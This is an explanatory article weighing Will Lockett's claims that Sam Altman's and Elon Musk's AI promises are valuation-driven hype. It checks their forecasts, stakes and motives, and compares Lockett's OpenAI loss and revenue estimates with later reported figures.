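# Will Lockett's critiques of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and AI industry hype

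## Who Will Lockett is and which claims Lockett disputes

Will Lockett publishes essays on technology in a newsletter, Planet Earth & Beyond, and on the blogging platform Medium. Many of them are about the artificial intelligence industry and two of its best-known executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. Lockett regards much of what the two men promise about AI as salesmanship.

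*William Lockett*, an author note on the popular science site Big Think, describes a British writer and former engineer interested in new technology, the space industry and climate change. The note does not mention the newsletter, but the name and subjects match. It also does not mention any background in AI research or finance, the two fields the essays on OpenAI rely on most, so readers have to judge the arguments by their figures and sources.

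Lockett writes bluntly, addressing the reader directly and giving the verdict first, as in the title of an October 2025 article, "You Have No Idea How Screwed OpenAI Actually Is". Readers can easily confuse it with Alberto Romero's *You Have No Idea How Screwed OpenAI Is* (2025), which appeared a few weeks later. Unlike Lockett's article, Romero's starts from a theory then in circulation that OpenAI's many deals, products and promises all serve to make the company too big to fail.

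Lockett had taken the pessimistic side before. In *AI Isn’t ‘Hitting A Wall.” Here Is Why*, Brena used an earlier Lockett title, "AI Has Officially Hit A Dead End", to represent one end of the debate, and Paul Pallaghy's remark that OpenAI's o3 model was "beyond human" to represent the other. Brena then answered a different author, so the piece shows Lockett's position but not the reasons for it. The headline now looks wrong as a forecast, because OpenAI and its rivals have since released far stronger models.

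### The terms in dispute

Most of what Altman and Musk say about AI is capability claims, or statements about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do. Anyone with access to a system can test a claim about what it does now, but a claim about the future is testable only if the speaker gives a date and defines success. The usual vocabulary makes success hard to define.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though companies and journalists define it slightly differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Independent's *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, a system that matches or surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A program that did most paid office work well but failed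 at puzzles a child can solve might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet The Independent's.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. The video journalist Cleo Abram described OpenAI's goal in nearly those words when introducing an interview with Altman after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The singularity is a related but looser term. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, describes it as a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it escapes human control and comprehension. The usual route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own intelligence without human input and each improvement makes it better at producing the next, so the gains compound. Because the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders notes, nobody can disprove a claim that it has arrived.

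A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A York University page describes hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", a phrase from OpenAI's own researchers. A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can write a sentence that sounds likely but is false. Because the false sentences read like the true ones, a company that gives a person's job to a language model may still have to pay someone to check the work, which uses up some of the money it hoped to save.

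An "AI bubble" means that investors have priced AI companies and data centers far above what their future earnings can justify. This is a claim about prices, so it can be true even if the technology works. Investors in British railways lost fortunes in the 1840s even though the trains kept running. Concern about overinvestment is not limited to the industry's critics, as Altman told reporters in August 2025 that he thought investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

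### What Altman has said

In September 2024 Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay on his personal blog, that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. The phrase is less exact than it sounds, since two thousand days from publication ends in spring 2030 and five thousand in 2038. By early December 2026 only about 800 days had passed, so the forecast has not failed, and on a generous reading it cannot fail for another decade.

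Altman made a stronger claim in *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, where he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI" as the company had traditionally understood the term. He gave no date for AGI, but said the first AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" in 2025. A month later, in *Three Observations*, he called AGI "a weakly defined term".

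In June 2025, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote that "the takeoff has started". In AI, "takeoff" means the period when AI progress begins to speed up further AI progress. Altman also predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to work out novel insights. It did, most clearly in mathematics, which is evidence against treating the whole list as hype.

In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people use it in so many ways. He had a point, as the definitions show, but this view is also convenient for an executive who had said in January that he was confident he could build AGI. Without an agreed definition, the January claim is now almost impossible to assess.

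In a blog essay on AI infrastructure the following month, Altman wrote that if AI stays on the trajectory OpenAI expects, then "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" it can figure out how to cure cancer. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The claim rests on an "if" and a "maybe", has no date, and appears in an argument for building far more data centers. Lockett's suspicion fits this kind of statement better than the forecast about novel insights.

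Altman's 2026 statements are harder to classify. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of his long August interview with the podcaster David Senra, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Altman expected AI to reshuffle the software industry quickly. Three years later, he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He used himself as an example. He has Codex, OpenAI's own agent, but he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years.

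That forecast was wrong, and Altman admitted it. What the error shows depends on why adoption has been slow. Altman says the models are capable enough but habits, company procedures and product design lag behind. A skeptic could conclude instead that firms have tried the product and found it less useful than promised. Slow adoption is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them would take evidence on what happens in firms that do reorganize around AI.

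Also in August, Altman proclaimed that we are already in "the Singularity", according to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026). The podcast is by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, both determined critics of the industry, and its report is secondhand and unfriendly. In September, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported him as saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

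His latest statement dates from December 6, 2026, when he said on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". This is odd because he had already said in June 2025 that the takeoff was under way and, if Bender and Hanna are right, in August 2026 that the singularity was already here. According to Sanders, Altman's predictions included nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. Altman gave no dates for them, and said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly.

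In the same conversation, Altman asked for limits, saying he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to cap how intelligent models may become relative to humans, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wants AI laboratories to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. Either request fits poorly with the idea that he is only selling, because sellers seldom ask for limits on their product. A determined skeptic would answer that warnings about a product's power also advertise it. That may be correct, but if both boasts and warnings count as marketing, nothing Altman could say would count against the theory, so the evidence has to come from something other than his statements.

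### What Musk has forecast

Musk gives dates more readily than Altman does, so his predictions are easier to check. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Fortune (2023) quoted him that July as planning "to build a good AGI" whose purpose would be to understand the universe. He was already predicting AI that outdoes people before he founded xAI.

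| When and where Musk said it | AI smarter than any single human | AI smarter than all humans together |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, interview with The New York Times | "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years, so by mid-2025 | no date |
| March 2024, post on X | 2025 | 2029 |
| December 2024, post on X | end of 2025 | perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certain by 2030 |
| January 2026, World Economic Forum in Davos | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

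The dates in the first three rows of the middle column have passed. So has the date Musk gave in April 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come within two years. Musk never set a test for "smarter", so one could argue about whether any of these predictions came true. But his remarks at Davos nearly settle the question, because he said in January 2026 that it might happen by the end of the year, which implies he did not think it had happened in 2025. The Davos date is still a few weeks away, and he gave 2027 as the fallback. The dates for AI smarter than humanity as a whole are all still in the future.

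Musk put the first milestone about a year away in March 2024, in December 2024 and again in January 2026. A forecast that keeps being pushed back like this deserves little weight. The missed dates are also poor evidence against the technology, because a year or two is a modest error for a prediction this large, and AI systems improved a great deal while Musk kept moving the date.

Musk's claims about Grok cover both existing and future models. Fortune (2025) reported that when Grok 4 launched in July 2025, he called it the smartest AI in the world and better than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously. Anyone could test that claim because the product was already available. In September 2025, The Independent reported Musk as claiming that the next version of Grok would reach AGI, but he had written on X only that he now thought xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI" with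 Grok 5. Some of the hype that readers attribute to executives comes from headline writers, and a critic who relies on headlines will overstate the case. Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model in November 2026, so his claim about it can't yet be tested.

People who distrust Musk's AI forecasts often point to his record with cars. In a podcast that Pomona College (2025) published, the host recalled his promise of a million self-driving cars by the end of the year and remarked that he keeps moving the goalposts. The host placed the promise in about 2015. Musk in fact made it in April 2019, for 2020, and missed it. The record is a good reason to discount any date Musk gives. It says much less about other people's dates, and the host went on to group Musk with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who had forecast human-level AI for the mid-2020s and had no cars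 to sell. (Legg did have an AI company.)

Lockett argues that Altman and Musk promise AI that can replace human workers because the promises raise the value of their companies, not because they can build it. Lockett also argues that OpenAI is in far worse trouble than most people realize.

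## Lockett's argument that AI promises serve to raise company valuations

Lockett's October 2025 article starts with how technology executives get rich, which is usually through the rising value of their shares rather than their companies' profits. A share gains value when other people will pay more for it, even if the company is losing money. A 1% stake is worth $1 billion when investors value the company at $100 billion, and $5 billion when they value it at $500 billion. OpenAI is not listed on a stock market, but its current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

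Lockett argues that share prices rise because investors judge AI companies by how much they spend on data centers. Spending is normally a cost, but he thinks investors reward it because they believe that enough computing power will produce AI that can replace workers, and that its owner will collect money that now goes on wages. While they believe this, an executive who announces a bigger data center raises the share price, and one who admits that the technology can't replace workers sinks it. So executives keep spending and promising, and hope to get out before the price falls.

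The claim about data center spending is the weakest part of Lockett's argument. Oracle's shares rose by about a third in a day in September 2025, after the company disclosed huge contracts to supply AI computing. Meta's fell by about 11% in a day that October, after it said it would spend more on AI. The difference seems to be that Oracle had customers for its data centers, while Meta was building for itself. Investors are apparently more discriminating than Lockett allows, and reward spending when they can see who will pay for it.

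The rest of the argument is stronger without the suggestion of a deliberate swindle. Even if every executive were sincere, the more optimistic ones would promise more, so they would raise more money, hire more people and build more. After a few years they would run the largest companies. The biggest promises would then come from the people with the most capital, and anyone who wanted to compete would have to match those promises.

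The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, took a similar view of AGI rhetoric in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It argued that AGI is such an abstract and absolute goal that it overrides ordinary questions, such as what the products are for and when they will make money. The essay *Are you feeling it?* likewise argues that talk of AGI serves to justify "dizzying down payments" on power plants and data centers, and quotes the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside Altman. Unlike these two analyses, Lockett's depends on who owns which shares.

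### Testing the argument on Altman

Altman does not fit easily into an argument about share prices because he owns almost no shares in OpenAI. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had none. In September 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI was discussing giving him a stake of about 7% as part of a plan to become a more conventional company, but he received no stake when the restructuring was completed in October 2025. The subject came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk* reported that Altman owned no equity directly but had a stake in a fund that had invested in the company.

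Altman has since described that stake as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, Dina (2026) reports that he now regrets not taking stock, partly because people distrust him for having none.

Lockett's claim about personal profit, as he states it, therefore fails for Altman, though it holds for some of his colleagues. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the court that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At the time, investors valued the company at $852 billion, so a 7% stake would be worth about $60 billion.

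Altman does have a financial stake in the AI boom outside OpenAI. Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), and the largest was a $1.7 billion stake in the fusion power company Helion Energy. Altman acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power, according to GeekWire, and for a while he also chaired Helion's board. The lawyer argued that Altman had used OpenAI to raise the value of his own investments.

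Forecasts that AI will need enormous amounts of electricity help Helion, which hopes to sell electricity, so Altman does have a financial motive to make them. But his potential gain is small compared with what a normal founder's stake in OpenAI would have brought him, and Helion's first commercial plant is still under construction. This suggests that he did not set out to get rich from promises about AI.

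Power is a more plausible motive. Dina reports that when Vanity Fair's interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true" and added that he wanted to do interesting, impactful work and leave a mark.

OpenAI's need for money best explains why even a chief executive with no shares would want a high valuation. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise what the work required, and put the total raised from private investors so far at $175 billion. The higher the valuation, the less ownership the company has to give up to raise more. At a valuation of $852 billion, it can raise another $10 billion by giving up a little over 1% of itself, but at a tenth of that valuation it would have to give up more than 10%.

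The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also benefits from a higher valuation. Its equity and share rights in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This gives Altman a charitable reason to promote the company, although the foundation's grants that year totaled only about $41 million.

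The repaired argument explains why Altman would promise a great deal, but it removes the reason to think he knows the promises are empty. In Lockett's account, executives expect a crash and plan to leave before it. But someone who wants power, or capital for OpenAI, has almost nothing to sell before the crash and loses when the valuation collapses.

Altman's handling of a stock market listing offers evidence both for and against Lockett's argument. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, as AP (2026) reported, and Altman was said to be holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September he ruled out a listing that year, giving safety as the reason. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the expected date had been 2027 for months, while the stated reason changed from valuation to readiness to safety. Lockett would predict that someone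 who cares about the price would wait for a trillion dollars, but waiting is a strange choice for someone who expects the price to collapse.

Skeptics often cite OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, for years its largest backer. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach it once it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

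The definition had a practical purpose, though. Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once AGI arrived, so it needed a threshold that OpenAI could not simply declare it had met, and a profit target provided one. The clause is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders don't believe in AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

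Altman has also talked expectations down. In January 2025, two weeks after he wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, rumors spread on X that the company had already done so in secret. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) describes his attempt to calm the rumors. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and he told fans to "cut your expectations 100x" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"*, 2025). Someone interested only in inflating the company could have let the rumor run, but the denial concerned only the next few weeks and left his larger promise in place. The following day, at the White House, he announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers.

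### Testing the argument on Musk

Musk owns large stakes in his companies, so he gets richer when their share prices rise. Lockett has applied a version of the argument to SpaceX. In excerpts from *Starship Is Going Nowhere* that the economist Brad DeLong reprinted in May 2026, Lockett attacks the company's plan to sell shares to the public. The excerpts deal with rockets and finance rather than Grok or xAI, so applying the argument to Musk's AI company extends Lockett's reasoning rather than reporting it.

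Lockett's case against SpaceX depends on Starship, its giant unfinished rocket. SpaceX meant to spend the money from the share sale on AI data centers in orbit and on its satellite internet service, Starlink. Both need extremely cheap launches, which only Starship could provide. By Lockett's count, SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship, against an initial budget of $5 billion, and had met four of its main targets, with 11 harder ones left. Without Starship, investors would be paying for orbital data centers that SpaceX could not build.

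Lockett's point about the dependence on cheap launches is sound, but his scorecard for Starship is less reliable. He counts Starship's never having reached orbit against it, but as a reader of DeLong's newsletter objected, SpaceX chose to fly the test in question just short of orbit to get data on re-entry. DeLong said he could not judge whether Lockett was right.

SpaceX's interest in AI dates largely from February 2026, when it took over xAI. Black (2026), in *Musk’s AI Startup Is a Payload SpaceX Can’t Afford*, gives the combined value as $1.25 trillion, with SpaceX accounting for $1 trillion, leaving $250 billion for xAI, although Parekh, in *Following playbook, Elon Musk merges xAI under SpaceX shell*, quotes a description of xAI as Musk's "most money-losing firm". Less than a year earlier, xAI had bought Musk's social network X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion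 (Sbeglia Nin, *In discount déjà vu deal, Elon Musk buys X again*). Musk controlled both sides of both deals, so neither price came from a buyer and seller with opposed interests.

Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) quotes an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, who said the merger "shifts the valuation story" from a rocket company to one that runs critical infrastructure. Axios also cited an earlier rescue, Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase in 2016 of SolarCity, another money-losing Musk company with a grand vision.

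Musk now envisions a network of up to a million satellites that would work as data centers, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) explains that the main attraction is energy, since solar panels in the right orbit get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. Cooling is harder, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Musk predicted that orbital data centers would be cheaper than those on Earth within two to three years, but Deutsche Bank did not expect their costs to come close until well into the 2030s, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026).

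Musk said the share sale would "bankroll" the effort to make SpaceX an AI powerhouse, according to Capacity's *Could SpaceX IPO pave way for one million space data centre satellites?* (2026). In June 2026, SpaceX offered about 556 million shares at $135 each, or roughly $75 billion in all, in the largest initial public offering on record. *Orbital Data Centers* (Struhsaker, 2026) puts the company's valuation in the offering at $1.77 trillion.

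The prospectus for that sale is the best evidence for Lockett's account. In it SpaceX claimed a total addressable market, meaning all the money customters might spend on the kinds of things it sells, of $28.5 trillion. *Portents Of Doom* (dshr, 2026) reports that $22.7 trillion of that, about four fifths, was for AI applications in businesses, which is equal to some 70% of US economic output. An addressable market is not a sales forecast, and companies routinely inflate the figure. But businesses could hardly spend that much on AI unless it did a large share of the work they now pay people for, and Lockett says the belief that it will do so holds up the price.

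DeLong calculated that SpaceX would need annual profits of $900 billion in ten years to justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, assuming that investors want a 4% annual return and that the shares will then trade at 25 times earnings. His figure is ten times too high, as those assumptions give about $90 billion. That is still nearly three times SpaceX's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace. Fortune reported on August 4 that quarterly revenue was $7.8 billion, well above what Wall Street expected, and that the stock had lost half its value.

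Some of the demand for SpaceX shares did not depend on belief in AI. In *Elon Musk, Human Ponzi Scheme*, the economist Krugman, who shares Lockett's view of Musk, complains that several stock indexes bent their rules to admit SpaceX early. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever is in it, so part of the money came from people who had never heard the company's promises about AI. Lockett argues that promises raise share prices by making investors believe them, which does not account for these purchases.

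There is also evidence that the data centers are worth something without the promises. In May 2026 SpaceX made a deal with Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals. The deal led Krietzberg (2026) to ask, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, whether Musk was giving up on leading models in favor of renting out computing power. Renting is less ambitious than building superintelligence, which the company was supposed to do, but it brings in real income.

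In November 2026 Musk conceded that xAI's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. He said this even though it could have hurt his listed stock, but he also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Altman had done something similar in January 2025. Both men were candid about the present but still promised future advances, which are what their investors are paying for.

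### Motive and truth

Lockett's argument is about why executives make promises, not whether the promises are true or whether the executives believe them. If Altman would predict AI that can replace workers whether or not OpenAI could build it, his prediction is not evidence either way, and a listener should rely on other evidence. That is a reason to ignore his prediction, not to believe the opposite, though readers often take this kind of argument that way.

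A promise can be a sales pitch and still be technically sound, even if its date is wrong by a decade. Orbital data centers are an example. The plan plainly helped to sell shares, yet Altman, who was fighting Musk in court and had nothing to gain from a higher SpaceX price, reportedly agreed with him on the physics and explored buying a rocket company (Axios, *Musk's bet on space-based AI*, 2026). The technology analyst Thompson argued in *xAI* that no financial model justifies the SpaceX offering, but that data centers in space are plausible.

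Musk made his April 2024 forecast while trying to raise billions for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion, as Fortune (2024) noted, which suggests a financial motive. But he had made a similar forecast in 2020, before xAI existed. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Both men held some version of these beliefs before they had an AI company to sell, which counts against the idea that they invented them for investors. Their confidence could still have grown, and their predicted dates moved closer, once money depended on these beliefs.

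Doubts about Altman's honesty have better support than doubts about his belief in AI. At the trial, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", and Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, Reuters reports. Altman said he was an honest businessman. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the *Elon Musk Podcast*, so the verdict did not decide who was right. The accusations mostly concern how Altman dealt with colleagues and directors, and someone can mislead a board while believing his own claims about superintelligence. A critic would need evidence such as a private forecast that contradicts Altman's public ones to show that he doesn't believe them.

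## Lockett's figures for OpenAI and what happened next

In an October 2025 article, Lockett tries to show that OpenAI can't pay for its computing power. That September, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced five more American sites for Stargate. OpenAI was then planning about 20 gigawatts of data centers, which would cost $1 trillion at roughly $50 billion a gigawatt. Lockett combined that figure with OpenAI's results for the first half of 2025. He estimated that the company was already losing $27 billion a year and calculated that it would lose about half a trillion dollars in 2029.

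### The $27 billion loss

Lockett got $27 billion by doubling OpenAI's $13.5 billion net loss for the first half of 2025. A net loss is all costs minus revenue, including accounting charges that use no cash. MEXC's *OpenAI Burns $2.5B Cash, Seeks $30B More After Massive Half-Year Loss* (2025) linked more than half of the loss to one such charge, for revaluing "convertible interest rights".

Investors held these rights instead of ordinary shares until OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Boolchandani (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO Books Got Leaked. It’s Burning $34 Billion a Year*, explains that OpenAI had to record the rights as a liability under US accounting rules and revalue them every quarter. If they rose in value from $20 billion to $27 billion, OpenAI would record a $7 billion loss without paying out any cash. The loss grew because investors thought the company was worth more. Doubling the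 loss assumes that the valuation will rise by about as much again in the next six months, which is inconsistent with a pessimistic view of the company.

Lockett also cites a first-half loss of $8 billion, which he credits to the Financial Times. DIGITIMES's *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25* reports a similar figure. An operating loss excludes financing and revaluation items, so it is a better guide to what ChatGPT costs than the net loss. Doubling it to estimate a full year gives about $16 billion. OpenAI used up less cash, $2.5 billion for the half year, partly because it pays its staff partly in stock.

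The full-year figures came out in June 2026, when the blogger Ed Zitron, one of the industry's harshest critics, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and the Financial Times verified them. The last column below comes from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half doubled | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.3 billion | $8.6 billion | $13.07 billion |
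| Operating loss | $7.8 billion | $15.6 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Net loss | $13.5 billion | $27 billion | $38.53 billion |

So Lockett's $27 billion was too low. Much of the difference came from the same revaluation, because OpenAI's valuation kept climbing. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI spent $34bn on AI last year, says Financial Times* (2026) puts the charge at $30 billion, while Zitron gives $41.55 billion for the convertible interests and warrants together. Boolchandani doesn't expect another such charge, because the restructuring replaced the rights.

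But the operating loss was also about a third higher than doubling would suggest, and no revaluation explains that. OpenAI's own forecast was also too low. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI told investors in the summer of 2025 to expect spending of roughly $22 billion that year. The accounts show $34 billion, although the forecast may have left out stock pay.

The Financial Times also calculated an adjusted operating loss of $8 billion for the whole of 2025. This differs from Lockett's $8 billion, which covers only six months. The adjusted figure leaves out stock pay and computing credits from Microsoft. Neither required cash that year, but OpenAI did use the computing and will have to pay for more when the credits run out.

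### Revenue growth

Lockett was most clearly wrong about OpenAI's revenue, which he predicted would grow by 56% in 2025 and more slowly after that. It grew by about 250%, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025.

The 56% matches growth from $5.5 billion in 2024 to $8.6 billion in 2025, the second figure being the first half's revenue doubled. But the $5.5 billion was OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, according to a news report that Willison quotes, and not what it earned in 2024. Annual recurring revenue is recent subscription and other regular income scaled up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, the pace in December is far above the year's average, so using it as the 2024 figure made the starting point too high. Doubling the first half made the 2025 figure too low, because OpenAI earned about twice as much in the second half.

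Lockett could have avoided the error. On September 30, 2025, Cyprus Mail (2025) reported, citing The Information, that OpenAI's first-half revenue was about 16% higher than its revenue for all of 2024. The company was aiming for $13 billion for the full year, a target it hit almost exactly.

### The record in 2026

OpenAI's revenue and losses have both kept growing. The table uses operating losses that include stock pay, so the quarterly figures are roughly comparable with the audited annual ones.

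| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.63 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $1.84 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | $1.35 |

The revenue for the first two quarters comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, and the losses come from Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*. For the third quarter, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that revenue almost tripled from a year earlier and that the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure excludes stock pay,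 which was another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

OpenAI took in $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 71% more than in all of 2025, so its growth for the full year will be at least 71%. Growth has inevitably slowed from 250% in 2025, but far less than Lockett forecast.

Lockett did much better on losses. OpenAI lost about $35 billion from operations in those nine months, more than the $27 billion he gave for a full year, and no revaluation of investors' rights inflated that loss. His benchmark was a forecast that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces $14 Billion Deficit as Infrastructure Bills Spark Severe Bankruptcy Risk* gives the same figure. OpenAI's losses passed $14 billion before the end of June.

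Some of the new revenue was expensive to get. Dina attributes it to aggressive price cuts as well as new models and a push into AI agents, and Outlook Business reports that OpenAI subsidizes its many users who don't pay. Even so, after two bad quarters, the loss per dollar of revenue fell sharply in the third. That is what one would expect if OpenAI were spreading its research costs over more sales, but one good quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

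Anthropic's results make it harder to blame OpenAI's losses on the technology itself, because a company can apparently sell language models at this scale and come close to breaking even. Dina reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, so the revenue gap is smaller than it looks, but the difference in losses is too large for this to explain.

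In October 2026, OpenAI also had to lower its annualized revenue figure, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, to about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that people took this as an admission that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their leaders claimed.

The lower number still implies growth. Dina reports that OpenAI told investors it had reached the $50 billion pace by the end of September. Revenue for the whole third quarter works out to only $40 billion a year. OpenAI has signed contracts that only make sense if its revenue keeps multiplying.

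### The half-trillion-dollar loss

Lockett forecasts that OpenAI will lose $525 billion in 2029. He calculates that data centers that cost $1 trillion to build will cost 26% of that, or $260 billion, to run each year. He assumes that this is 40% of OpenAI's costs, which makes the total $650 billion, and then subtracts revenue of $125 billion.

The revenue figure is favorable to OpenAI. Capital Brief reported that it was OpenAI's own target for 2029, and Lockett didn't believe the company was growing nearly fast enough to reach it. Growth of 56% a year from $8.6 billion would have produced only about $51 billion.

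The timetable is less fair to OpenAI. The Financial Times spread the $1 trillion over the next decade, according to Asianet Newsable, so a good part of it would fall after 2029. Some of the plans had dates close to 2029, however. Fortune (2025) described Stargate at its launch in January 2025 as a four-year project, and Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, gives the end of 2029 as the date for 10 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom.

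Construction has also been slow. The first two buildings at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, went up in a record 12 months, but by June 2026 the project had fallen behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the research firm Cleanview. Zitron wrote in 2026 that only two of Abilene's eight buildings were earning revenue. Delays hurt OpenAI because it needs the computing power, but they also postpone its bills.

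OpenAI will not own most of these buildings. Under their $300 billion contract, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI pays to use them, an arrangement an investor complained about in Fortune's *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’* (2025). The same article quotes Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who wrote that he was "not an AI bubble person" but could see why the deal worried investors. According to a Financial Times analysis that Fortune reported, OpenAI's suppliers had taken on about $96 billion of debt by November 2025, and they will still owe that money if OpenAI can't pay them.

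Renting also changes what the $1 trillion means. TechCrunch's *OpenAI has five years to turn $13 billion into $1 trillion* describes it as money OpenAI has committed to spend over a decade. On that reading, it averages $100 billion a year and already includes the cost of running the sites, so adding 26% a year for that cost would count it twice.

If the trillion is instead the cost of building the sites, electricity comes nowhere near the 26%. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, which costs about $0.6 billion at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. Estimates of the build cost in Where's Your Ed At range from $32.5 billion a gigawatt, based on Abilene, to Barclays' $50–60 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the computing hardware alone at $50 billion. A year's electricity therefore costs between 1% and 2% of the build cost.

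Chips cost more than electricity because they go out of date and have to be replaced. The developer's share of the work at Abilene cost about $12.5 billion a gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion in all, that leaves $37.5 billion for hardware. Replacing the hardware every five years costs $7.5 billion a year, about 12 times the electricity bill. Spreading the cost of the buildings over 20 years adds $0.6 billion a year, and interest at 8% on the whole $50 billion adds $4 billion. With electricity, the total is about $12.7 billion a year, or 25% of the build cost.

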